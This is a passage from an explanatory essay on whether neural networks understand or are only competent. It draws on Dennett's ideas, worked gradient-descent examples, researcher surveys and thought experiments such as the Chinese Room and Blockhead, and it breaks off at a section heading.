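# Do neural networks understand, or are they only competent? What generalisation shows

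## How networks learn, and what competence and comprehension mean

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions that somebody wrote out. Neural networks now translate between languages, look for tumours in medical images and hold conversations. Researchers disagree about whether a network that does such things well also understands what it is doing. One possible answer is that it has what the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) called "competence without comprehension", the ability to do clever things without grasping why they work. People who credit networks with more than that often point to generalisation, which is success on cases that were not among the examples they learned from.

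For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) in May and June 2022. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. The figure is based on 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, roughly 5% of everyone who met that condition. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite it as a sign of stark division, but they attribute it to all 480 people who completed the questionnaire.

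Two respondents on opposite sides of the even split could still have agreed about the machines, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. The statement was also about what some model could do in principle, not about any particular model of 2022. Agreement rose to 67% when the imagined model could also learn from images or other sensory data. In the United States, 61% of respondents accepted the text-only statement, compared with 31% in Europe.

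The machines have changed a great deal since then, and many models now take in images and sound and operate other software, but the disagreement has lasted. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests what such models have learned, told the Harvard Gazette in July 2025 that "there's definitely no consensus" (*Does AI understand?*). *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, reports that the field of artificial intelligence has not agreed on what understanding in a machine would be. The field also "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues.

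Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps. One argues that the models understand because they write fluently and score well on tests designed to measure understanding. The other replies that predicting words teaches a network the form of language but not its meaning, since the network has no experience of the world that the words are about. Neither camp disputes how the systems are made.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

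A neural network does a long series of simple calculations. It takes in numbers (the brightness of each dot in a picture, for instance), multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. It repeats this layer after layer until it has an output. The weights usually start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts the weights until the output is good.

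To adjust the weights, engineers need a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss, and a rule for reducing it. The standard rule is gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with one weight is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose its task is to convert yards into feet. It computes *w* × *x*, where *x* is the length in yards and *w* is the weight. Its only training example is that 2 yards make 6 feet. The weight happens to start at 1.

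- The prediction is 1 × 2 = 2. The target is 6, so the squared error, which serves as the loss, is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The slope of the loss is the rate at which it changes as *w* increases. Calculus gives 2 × *x* × (prediction − target) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error.
- The new weight is the old one minus the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.
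- The prediction is now 3.6, and the error has fallen to (3.6 − 6)² = 5.76.

A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. After ten steps the weight is 2.99. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8 and the error would grow to 31.36. Training a large network uses the same arithmetic, with a separate slope for every weight, usually averaged over a batch of examples at each step.

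The weight settles near 3 because a yard contains three feet, but that fact appears nowhere in the procedure. The update uses an input, a target, a slope and a step size, and no reason why the answer should be 3. The same four lines would produce the same 3 if the task were to count the wheels on a row of tricycles. A large trained network could still contain something like a reason, since training may build up more in billions of weights than it can in one. But no engineer wrote the reasons in, so the only way to find out whether they are there is to examine the finished network.

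That examination is hard. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn what the code does in a course. Researchers can inspect every weight and recompute every operation, yet Lillicrap and Kording thought nobody could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

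Their explanation is that a trained network takes most of its content from the world, and much of the world cannot be compressed into a short set of rules. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, although the game can run in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has found a comparably short set for Go, and there is little reason to expect one for recognising everything that appears in photographs. This difficulty concerns what people understand about networks rather than what a network might understand about cats, but it affects the dispute because researchers cannot settle it by reading the program. Researchers have since traced some of the steps inside trained networks, but van Duijn and colleagues still rate such evidence as sparse for the understanding of language.

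### Training data, test data and new cases

A low error on the training examples proves little, because a network with enough weights can memorise them, storing them like entries in a table. Engineers therefore train the network on one part of their data, the training data, and then measure its error on the rest, the test data. Stratos Idreos, a Harvard computer scientist, gave the Harvard Gazette the example of a network that learns from hundreds of medical images with tumours and hundreds without. The important test is whether it can classify an image it has never received.

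New cases vary in how much they differ from the training examples. A learner driver who has memorised the examiner's route will pass on that route and be lost on any other. A driver who can manage an unfamiliar street in the same town has generalised in-distribution, because the street comes from the same stock of streets as the ones used for practice. Driving safely in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road is out-of-distribution generalisation, because the new case differs systematically from everything in the lessons. For the tumour network, a held-back image from the same hospital is in-distribution, while an image from another hospital with a different make of scanner may well be out-of-distribution.

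The gap between the two kinds matters because several rules can fit the same data. The single example of 2 yards and 6 feet fits both "multiply by three" and "add four", but for 5 yards these rules give 15 and 9. In the worked example, the engineer excluded the wrong rule in advance by choosing a network that can only multiply. Large networks can learn far more rules. If most of the tumour images had come from one scanner, a network could do well by telling scanners apart, and testing it on held-back images from the same collection would not reveal this. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a regularity that gives right answers on the usual data but is not what the task is about.

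Many researchers have out-of-distribution success in mind when they connect generalisation with intelligence. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), giving them a list of ten possible criteria of intelligence. 86% counted generalisation as relevant, more than any other criterion. The survey defined it as "successfully handling new types of data and situations", so whether a system meets this criterion depends heavily on what counts as new. 54% said that the systems of the time lacked it, and 29% called those systems intelligent. The survey asked about intelligence, which is related to understanding but not the same, and it predates the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

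### Language models

Much of the present dispute concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of a word. Given "The cat sat on the", the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Gradient descent then shifts the weights so that the right token becomes more probable. Because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, nobody has to label the examples, and engineers can repeat the step over terabytes of web pages and books. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was prominent in the debate of 2022, had 175 billion weights. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it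 to the text and runs the network again. After training a model to predict tokens, developers usually train it further, for instance on dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers.

With training data on that scale, it is hard to say what counts as a new case. Vafa described to the Harvard Gazette a question about the order in which to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass. Language models answer it correctly, though it was "presumably" not in their training data. The qualification is necessary because outsiders can seldom search everything a commercial language model has processed, whereas a tumour researcher can check which images went into training. A question with new wording may also closely resemble thousands of others.

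### Competence and comprehension

In his 2012 Atlantic essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, Dennett drew the idea of competence without comprehension from a comparison of Darwin's theory of evolution with Alan Turing's theory of computing machines. The essay doesn't formally define the terms, but its examples make their meaning fairly clear. Competence is the ability to do a task well, whatever produces that ability. A pocket calculator is competent at addition. Comprehension, or understanding, is a grasp of why something is so or why a method works, and the ability to use it. The one-weight network is competent at converting yards to feet once its weight has reached 3. A pupil who knows what a yard is can do the same sum, and can also convert feet back to yards or notice that a ruler is misprinted.

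Dennett treated comprehension as a matter of degree. He wrote that a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when instructed to. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett said he sorta understands E = mc² himself. He denied that there is a principled line above which true comprehension begins. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) added that comprehension is "partial and variable, even in our own species", and that competence comes first. On this view, whether a large network comprehends has no plain yes or no answer, and calling it competent without comprehension is a claim about how little it comprehends, and of what.

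Linguists use "competence" in another sense. For Noam Chomsky, competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a child who fails a test of whether she can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. She may have the capacity and fail only because she misread the question. Likewise, a language model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

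A machine can be competent in Dennett's sense but not in Chomsky's. If a chatbot answers arithmetic questions correctly by using a shortcut, it is competent at those questions in Dennett's sense, though it may or may not comprehend them. In Chomsky's sense, its performance is good but its competence is in doubt. Dennett distanced himself from the Chomskyan picture. He thought most versions of it assumed that speakers must understand what words are, and what they mean, before they can really use them. He held instead that people first learn to use words, and that comprehension slowly follows from the practice.

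## The argument from how networks are made

Dennett's phrase lends itself to an argument that someone could make about any neural network before testing it. The argument starts from the way training works and concludes that the trained network has no comprehension. In numbered steps it runs as follows:

1. Good design can arise although nobody involved grasps the reasons why it is good.
2. Memes, which are units of culture such as words or techniques that people copy from one another, spread and improve in this way.
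3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a neural network in this way too.
4. Intelligent design is the mark of comprehension. (In Dennett's sense the term means purposeful design by someone who grasps the reasons for it. It has nothing to do with creationism.)
5. Neural networks lack intelligent design, so they are only competent.

Dennett supplied most of the material for this argument, although his view that comprehension comes in degrees fits badly with the word "only" in step 5. The first three steps hold up fairly well once the comparison between memes and weights is made more modest, but step 5 does not follow from step 4.

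### Design that nobody understood

Darwin's theory of natural selection is the oldest support for step 1. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit many of their parents' traits. Over many generations this produces eyes and wings that nobody planned. Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a Victorian critic, complained that the theory was a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett adopted the phrase because he thought MacKenzie had described the theory accurately and was wrong only to be outraged by it.

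Dennett credited Turing with a second inversion. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and the people who did the job often had mathematics degrees and understood the sums they did. Turing saw that a machine could get the same answers without that understanding, by following simple enough rules.

Dennett's favourite illustration compares an Australian termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks strikingly similar. Gaudí worked from drawings and gave orders to assistants, who gave orders to builders. The termites have no drawings, and their queen directs nothing. Tufts Now, the news site of the university where Dennett taught, quoted him in 2017 as saying there is "no architect termite". Each termite reacts to whatever it meets nearby, and together they build a mound that regulates the colony's temperature and gases.

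The mound's shape still has a reason, because colonies that built badly died out. Dennett called such reasons free-floating, a term Thomas Nagel explains in his 2017 review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* for The New York Review of Books. A free-floating reason explains why a design exists, though no termite has that reason in mind.

The French philosopher Alain described how fishing communities in Brittany copied the boats that came back from the sea. A badly shaped boat was more likely to sink, so it was copied less often, and over the generations the boats became more seaworthy. The builders may have had theories about hulls, some right and some wrong. Good theories could speed up the improvement a little, but it did not depend on them.

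A boat design of this kind is a meme in the sense the biologist Richard Dawkins gave the word in the 1970s. Dennett thought words were the best examples of memes, since few have an author and children pick them up without trying. People can also copy words they do not understand. Dennett once asked a lecture audience to repeat "Mundify the epigastrium" three times. They did so perfectly, though he assumed nobody in the room knew what it meant. Such accurate copying is possible because English speakers sort what they hear into a small set of sounds (44, according to Tufts Now), and so correct small errors.

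A meme can spread without being an improvement. A catchphrase, for example, may spread only because it is catchy, and Dennett compared much of culture to the cold virus, which is good for nothing except its own replication. Step 2 therefore holds for techniques that spread because they work, such as boat designs that kept boats afloat, but not for memes in general.

### Three dimensions of design

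Dennett drew a cube to compare such cases, adapting a diagram by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Its three dimensions are how much comprehension goes into a design, whether control is local or global, and whether the search for a better design is random or directed. Natural selection is at one corner, with no comprehension, local control and random search, and designers such as Gaudí, Picasso and Turing are at the opposite corner. Dennett drew the cube for culture, but its dimensions also apply to gradient descent.

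| Process | Comprehension | Control | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites building a mound | None | Local: each insect reacts to its surroundings | Little: inherited routines steer the work |
| Boat builders copying survivors | Little needed | Local: each builder copies a boat that returned | Mostly random: the sea sorts the results |
| Gradient descent | None | Global: one loss governs every weight | Directed, but only one small step ahead |
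| Gaudí designing a church | Extensive | Global: plans and a chain of command | Directed towards a finished building |

Dennett put the termite mound in the middle ground rather than the Darwinian corner, presumably because termites follow reliable routines instead of building by trial and error. The boat builders belong nearer that corner, but they move away from it the more their theories about hulls are right and affect the boats they build.

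Gradient descent combines features that are separate in Dennett's examples. Its control is central, since a single loss, computed from the whole network's output, determines the change to every weight. Its search is directed, because the slope shows which way to move each weight. But the slope describes the loss only near the current weights, so the procedure contains nothing like Gaudí's idea of the finished church. Central control and a definite direction evidently don't require comprehension.

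Engineers choose the number of layers, the data and the loss, and they have reasons for their choices. Making a network therefore combines some intelligent design with a great deal of blind adjustment.

A process can also move within the cube. Dennett held that human culture began near the Darwinian corner and has been moving towards the other one, a shift he called de-Darwinizing. Early words had no authors, but scientists now coin terms on purpose. Similarly, "meme" was first a name for cultural items without an author, but people now hold competitions to design an internet meme that will go viral.

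### How far weights resemble memes

Step 3 puts the adjustment of weights in the same class as the spread of memes. Godfrey-Smith's definition of evolution by natural selection, quoted in the review in The New York Review of Books, requires a population whose members vary in ways that are inherited and that cause them to reproduce at different rates. Memes can meet these conditions, with imitation in place of heredity, but an ordinary training run does not.

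When one person picks up a word from another, both then have it. A training step, by contrast, overwrites a network's weights with nearly identical ones, so the network continues from step to step but does not reproduce. Engineers save copies during training, but those copies do not normally compete to shape the next step.

Memes vary because people mishear, misremember and improvise, and many variants circulate at once. Gradient descent involves some randomness, in the starting weights and in the choice of examples for each batch, but it does not generate a range of slightly different networks to choose from.

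Selection requires rival variants, which gradient descent lacks. Some finished boats survived the sea and others were wrecked, whereas gradient descent uses the loss to calculate a slope. Engineers also set the standard of success, the loss, before training begins, while evolution, as Dennett wrote in 2018, "simultaneously discovers both means and ends".

Copying boats and gradient descent differ most in how they search for improvements. A builder who copies a boat with a small accidental change cannot tell in advance whether the change will help. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error to choose each change, so in the yards-to-feet network it increased the weight from the first step.

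Still, both processes improve a design through many small changes, and neither needs anyone to know why the result works. These similarities are enough for step 3, which doesn't need the claims about copying and competition.

### When random mutation matches gradient descent

A mathematical result narrows the gap between blind and directed search. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a method of training that never calculates a slope. Neuroevolution is the general name for training networks by mutation, and they studied its simplest form:

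- Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so increases and decreases are equally likely.
- Calculate the loss again.
- If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen by an amount Δ*U*, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), and otherwise restore the old weights.
- Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the procedure is. With β at 1,000, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.001 has a 0.37 probability of surviving, and one that raises it by 0.01 almost never survives. With β at infinity, no mutation that raises the loss survives.

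Under the strict version, the one-weight network starts with a weight of 1 and a loss of 16. A mutation to 1.1 lowers the loss to 14.44, so the procedure keeps it. A mutation to 0.9 raises the loss to 17.64, so the procedure undoes it. Because the procedure keeps only increases, the weight climbs towards 3. If σ is 0.1, the weight rises by about 0.04 per attempt on average and gets close to 3 in roughly 50 attempts.

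The proof for finite β starts with a tiny mutation, which changes the loss by about the mutation's size times the slope. Downhill mutations always survive, but an uphill one survives with a probability of about 1 minus β times the rise. Rejecting some uphill mutations leaves a net downhill drift, which for each weight averages (βσ²/2) × slope per attempt. This is the update rule of gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Each run also has random noise, which averages out over many independent runs. In the strict version, the average drift has a fixed length of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope, which matches a variant called clipped gradient descent.

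Whitelam and colleagues also ran the comparison on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. One had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. When they averaged its weights over 100 runs of strict mutation, they got essentially the same network as gradient descent produced. For a smaller network, with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs was also close to the gradient descent result, though the largest weights differed somewhat.

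The match is exact only in the limit as the mutations shrink to zero. With larger mutations the network may still learn, but by a different path, and with very large ones it does not learn in any practical time. The proof also covers only mutations to the weights of a single network. Methods that exchange information between networks in a population, or that mutate the wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

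The proof connects gradient descent with trial and error, but not with the spread of culture, so it does little to support the comparison with memes. It shows that a calculated direction is not essential, because blind trial and error can lead to the same network on average. But Whitelam and colleagues stress that the match requires no population. A single network that mutates and keeps its improvements has no offspring or rivals, so it fails Godfrey-Smith's definition, as gradient descent does.

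The two methods also differ enormously in efficiency, which gives engineers good reason to calculate the slope. By the formula for the strict version, an attempt moves the network downhill by 0.4σ on average, while the full mutation has a length of about σ√*N* in a network with *N* weights. In a network the size of GPT-3, the downhill movement is about a millionth of the mutation's length.

Two networks with the same weights behave the same way and contain the same internal steps. If a blind method and a directed method can arrive at the same network, then how the network was found cannot determine whether it comprehends anything.

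### Two readings of "lacks intelligent design"

The claim in step 5 that networks lack intelligent design can mean that no designer who grasped the reasons set the weights, which is a claim about origin. It can also mean that a network is not itself a designer that grasps reasons and works from them, which is a claim about ability. The argument seems to succeed because the claim about origin is established and then substituted for the claim about ability.

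The claim about origin is largely true, since nobody chose billions of individual weights for a reason. But it implies a lack of comprehension only if step 4 means that nothing can comprehend unless a comprehending designer made it. Humans are a counterexample, because natural selection produced the human brain and comprehends nothing. The brain's working parts don't comprehend either. Dennett compared the brain to a termite colony, with neurons even more clueless than termites and no neuron in charge. Gaudí had such a brain, so if clueless origins or clueless parts ruled out comprehension, he did not comprehend the church he designed.

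The requirement would also lead to a regress, since every comprehending designer would need an earlier one. Dennett thought Darwin had overturned this picture of creation. In his book he traced all comprehension back to "uncomprehending competences compounded over time". A designer's comprehension also does not pass into the product. The engineers who designed the pocket calculator understood arithmetic thoroughly, but the calculator has at most the minimal "sorta" understanding that Dennett granted to a processor.

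If step 4 concerns ability, it is much more plausible. Someone who can plan a church, explain why a column leans and change the plan when the ground turns out to be soft comprehends a good deal about building. But steps 1 to 3 describe only how the network is trained, not what it can do afterwards, so the claim that it lacks such abilities needs separate evidence.

This gap is easy to overlook. In *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?*, Grabarczyk (2019) uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, as an example of competence without comprehension. He likens it to a witch-doctor who can show what works but cannot explain why, and writes that "there is simply no rationale behind its competence". He may be right, but his grounds are that AlphaZero trained itself and cannot put its reasons into words, and we cannot tell from either fact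 what happens inside the network when it selects a move. Grabarczyk also observes that when he searches for a word, it pops into his mind by a process he knows nothing about, although he is a competent speaker. Someone who looked only at that process would miss whatever he does comprehend.

How a system came about is still some evidence of whether it understands. If a process is known to produce competence without comprehension, competence alone does not prove comprehension. Dennett recommended this caution about animals, taking "lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis", a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. A system's history also suggests when comprehension might appear. In Tufts Now's summary of Dennett's view, natural selection let competence produce some comprehension when this was useful, as in a chimpanzee that works out how to fish for ants with a twig.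 By the same reasoning, gradient descent could build some comprehension into a network if that reduced the loss more than simpler methods did.

### Whether memes explain comprehension

Dennett used memes to explain how Gaudí could comprehend anything if his neurons were clueless. He described words and methods as thinking tools that people acquire from their culture without having to design them. These tools let a brain do things it could not do without them. "Communicating with others is what drives our capacity to communicate with ourselves," he told Tufts Now. Whatever comprehension people gained from using words then helped them make further advances.

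Grabarczyk accepts the distinction between competence and comprehension but denies that memes explain how one leads to the other, because he thinks Dennett takes meaning for granted. Dennett had defended the existence of memes by pointing out that words are memes and that nobody doubts words exist. Grabarczyk replies that this defence covers words only as sounds or marks. Some British friends of his saw the word "kurczaki", Polish for "chickens", on a shop window in Poland, found the sound funny and began to use it for anything bizarre. They had copied the sound without its meaning. Grabarczyk argues that Dennett's account of comprehension needs people to pick up meanings along with sounds, and that Dennett has no theory of how they do it.

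The best reply on Dennett's behalf is that a learner acquires a word's sound before its meaning. She copies the sound, then adjusts her use of it, mostly without noticing, until it roughly matches other people's. Dennett's book attributes this to "unconscious, involuntary statistical analysis" of what children encounter. Grabarczyk's friends learned the sound but did not adjust their use. With this reply, Dennett no longer has to assume a ready-made meaning at the start, but he still has to explain why well-adjusted use should amount to a grasp of reasons. If children come to comprehend words partly through statistical analysis they are unaware of, then the fact that a network's training is statistical cannot by itself show that the network comprehends nothing.

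Grabarczyk's other objection is that Dennett gives no way to tell whether two things are the same meme. He tests this with three pairs of words. The English and Polish words "idea" have the same spelling and meaning but sound slightly different. English "actually" and Polish "aktualnie" resemble each other, but the Polish word means "currently". English "son" and Ancient Greek "huios" have the same meaning and come from the same prehistoric root, but they sound nothing alike. A theory of how memes spread should include a rule for counting them, and Grabarczyk cannot find one.

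Dennett's book contains the beginnings of a rule, in a passage that Grabarczyk quotes. All the tokens (individual utterances or inscriptions) that descend from one ancestor token form a type, "which is thus like a species". Descent then determines which memes are related. The friends' "kurczaki" is an offshoot of the Polish word, whatever they use it for, and "son" and "huios" are distantly related. It remains vague where one meme ends and another begins, but biologists face similar vagueness when one species splits into two, and they still study evolution. But this reply relates memes by descent regardless of their meaning, and Dennett needed meaning for comprehension.

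Even with both replies, Dennett doesn't fully explain the crucial step. Grabarczyk asks why a growing stock of competences should ever turn into comprehension. He also notes that Dennett says in one place that comprehension is never the source of competence, and in another that people need comprehension to handle some of the more complex memes. Grabarczyk prefers an account based on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which people who cooperate have to explain themselves to one another. Their explanations may start as little more than guesses about their own automatic behaviour, but the community accepts some reasons and rejects others, so people learn to give the right ones. Grabarczyk notes that this account does not need memes.

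The case against step 5 doesn't depend on settling this dispute. People comprehend things, though they are made of parts that comprehend nothing, so comprehension can arise from such parts even if nobody has yet fully described how.

### Degrees of comprehension

Dennett thought minds evolved gradually, but he used four kinds of imaginary creature to mark stages in that evolution. A Darwinian creature inherits its behaviour. A Skinnerian creature tries things out and repeats what brings a reward. A Popperian creature tests its options on an internal model before it acts. A Gregorian creature also has thinking tools from its culture, above all words. Dennett called these creatures cartoons and expected real animals to fall between them. His example is a rat that learns from a single bad experience to avoid a certain smell. The rat seems to have updated a model of what is dangerous, but it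 relies so heavily on smell that it is easy to trick. Dennett described this as "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

Gradient descent resembles the learning of a Skinnerian creature, since results gradually reshape behaviour, but the trained network need not be at the Skinnerian level itself. Training might leave it with a model it can use to test options, or with something like the rat's simpler substitute. There is also no guarantee that enough small adjustments will produce comprehension. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck doubted that merely "turning the knobs on a set of existing traits" could account for what is new in human behaviour. Dennett agreed that it was not obvious how this could work, and he sketched the intermediate steps without claiming to have a tested theory.

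### Borrowed comprehension and counterfeit people

Dennett was more sceptical about AI than his gradualism required. He regarded machine comprehension as parasitic on human comprehension. He considered Google Translate, for example, merely competent at a task that requires comprehension in people. At the end of his 2017 book, he hoped that new systems would remain "parasitic" and be "tools, not collaborators". He feared that people would "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and hand them authority too early.

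In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues similarly argue that large models are more like writing, print and internet search than intelligent agents, because the models give people access to information that other people created. Networks do depend on human culture, but this does not separate them from people as clearly as the word "parasitic" implies. By Dennett's own theory, Gaudí too owed his comprehension to words and methods he had taken from others. A system that borrows its materials might only rearrange them, or it might understand them well enough to use them for something new.

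The anthropologist Terrence Deacon emphasised that computers are also parasitic in a more physical sense. They draw their energy from a socket and depend on people for repairs, whereas a living cell has to feed and repair itself. Deacon thought that designers who put these problems off would end up with the wrong architecture. Dennett disagreed with Deacon's book but took the point seriously. In 2013 he conjectured that truly creative, open-ended intelligence might need parts like real neurons, which compete for work to stay alive. He thought that the simplified model neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a distant ancestor of the units in today's networks, had outlived its usefulness. This is also an argument from how networks are made, and a better one than the argument in five steps, because it predicts limits on what the finished systems can do. Its strong form looks less plausible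 now that networks of such simple units can plan and make discoveries.

In his last years Dennett's main worries about AI were deception and the loss of trust, according to Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023). It quotes his essay for The Atlantic, which called "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human beings online, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he wanted the law to forbid making them. He had long taken the idea of superintelligent machines less seriously. In his 2017 book, which Philosophy Break quotes, he allowed that they were possible in principle but thought the task of building them was "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than enthusiasts claimed. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he answered "Yawn!" to the idea that conscious machines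 might take over the world.

These remarks do not support step 5, because a machine needs only competence to pass for a person. During a video call, Dennett told his interviewer that the man on the interviewer's screen might be a fake. Such a fake could deceive the interviewer without understanding any of Dennett's arguments, and understanding them all would not make it any less dangerous.

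## What would count as understanding

A fake Dennett on a video call might say everything the real one would have said. Philosophers and linguists have long used imaginary systems that produce the right words to ask what else understanding requires. John Searle imagined a man who follows rules for using symbols without knowing what they mean. Ned Block imagined a machine that never works anything out. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that has had no contact with the things people are talking about.

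### A man who follows rules

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room. People outside pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows written instructions in English to choose which characters to send back. His replies convince them that he speaks Chinese, but he has no idea what the conversation is about. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position. It handles symbols according to their shapes, and in his view following rules about shapes is not enough to know what the symbols mean.

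Searle's critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and any notes he makes. They argue that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although her neurons don't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand a word.

But that answer relies on what the man can report in English. He can't say in English what the last message was about, but if someone asks him in Chinese, the memorised rules produce a correct reply. His ignorance in English therefore does not settle whether the rules in his head amount to understanding. The critics have removed Searle's reason for denying that the system understands Chinese, though they have not proved that it does.

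Chen and colleagues recommend naming both the system and the thing it is supposed to understand, so that people don't argue about different claims without realising it. A language model by itself, the same model with internet access, and the model together with the person who prompts it are different systems, and a claim may be true of one but not another. The thing to be understood should be named just as precisely, because a system could understand English grammar without understanding what English speakers mean.

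### A machine that looks up every answer

Searle was vague about what the book contains. In 1981 the philosopher Block described a machine with the simplest possible contents, a stored list of answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recount how he imagined a large team of programmers, with "a very large grant and a lot of mechanical help", writing in advance a sensible answer to anything a judge might type. The machine, now usually called Blockhead, finds the judge's words in its memory and prints the stored answer. It converses as well as an adult, yet Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that it is not intelligent. Any intelligence its answers show belongs to the programmers.

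Blockhead's table would be too large to build. Suppose that the language has 10,000 words and that an exchange is 20 words long. The table then needs an entry for each of 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible exchanges, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe by common estimates. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ exchanges, or about 570 million for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Doubling the length to 40 words would raise the number to 10⁴⁰.

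Nobody can build such a machine, so a real system that converses well at length must compress, using the same machinery for many different inputs. This is the best answer to anyone who suspects that a fluent system is merely Blockhead. But a system could compress crudely, with thousands of shallow rules of thumb and a store of common phrases. A lookup table is also feasible for a small enough task, such as multiplying numbers up to twelve. So Block's main point, that right answers don't show how a system produced them, still holds.

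Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP lists measured distances for a fixed set of times. EQUATION computes *d* = ½ × *g* × *t*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP therefore understands falling objects better if understanding consists in scoring well, but EQUATION may understand them better if a score is only evidence of what is inside a program. The two programs also differ on times missing from the list. If 2.5 seconds is missing, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres.

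Millière and Buckner take as their null hypothesis that language models work like Blockhead, an imagined system that looks up its responses in a table. Dennett similarly took a lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis about animals. Millière and Buckner think the evidence counts against the Blockhead hypothesis, because language models can also blend patterns from their training data into new text. Showing that a system does more than look up responses doesn't establish what else it does.

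### Trained reactions and general procedures

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2023) gives part of an answer by distinguishing two kinds of step that a mind or a network can take from an input to an output. Someone who thinks "Fido is a dog" may move directly to "Fido barks". This step is good only because of what it is about, and it doesn't help with reasoning about parrots. Shea calls this content-specific computation. By contrast, the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" has a form that works equally well for robins or anything else. Shea calls this kind of general-purpose procedure non-content-specific computation.

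A basic image classifier mostly acquires a large collection of content-specific dispositions. Learning which pictures to label "train" barely helps it learn which to label "cherry". But the classifier as a whole is not a look-up table, because later layers can use the result of an earlier step many times. For example, a layer that detects edges helps it recognise both trains and cherries.

The two kinds of step should generalise differently. A trained reaction to trains will cover a new photograph of a train because it resembles the old ones. A general procedure will also cover subjects that never came up in training, so success outside the training distribution is better evidence of a general procedure. Trained reactions are fast but need many examples, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially when the right response depends on a long series of past inputs. General procedures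 need less preparation, but a system that can combine anything with anything may have too many possibilities to search. Shea argues that human concepts are powerful because they take part in both kinds of step. The sight of whiskers and fur can trigger the concept of a cat automatically, and the same concept can then be used in any argument about cats.

Which kind a given network uses is an empirical question. Shea finished the paper in 2021, before the present generation of language models. He cited signs that the layers of image networks work mainly by content-specific steps, and evidence that some parts of language networks perform more general operations, such as keeping track of which words refer to the same thing.

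However, following a general procedure is different from understanding. A pocket calculator applies one procedure to any pair of numbers and understands almost nothing. A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance is using a trained reaction, but she understands a great deal about tumours. Unlike the calculator, she can connect the answer with other things she knows.

### An octopus on the line

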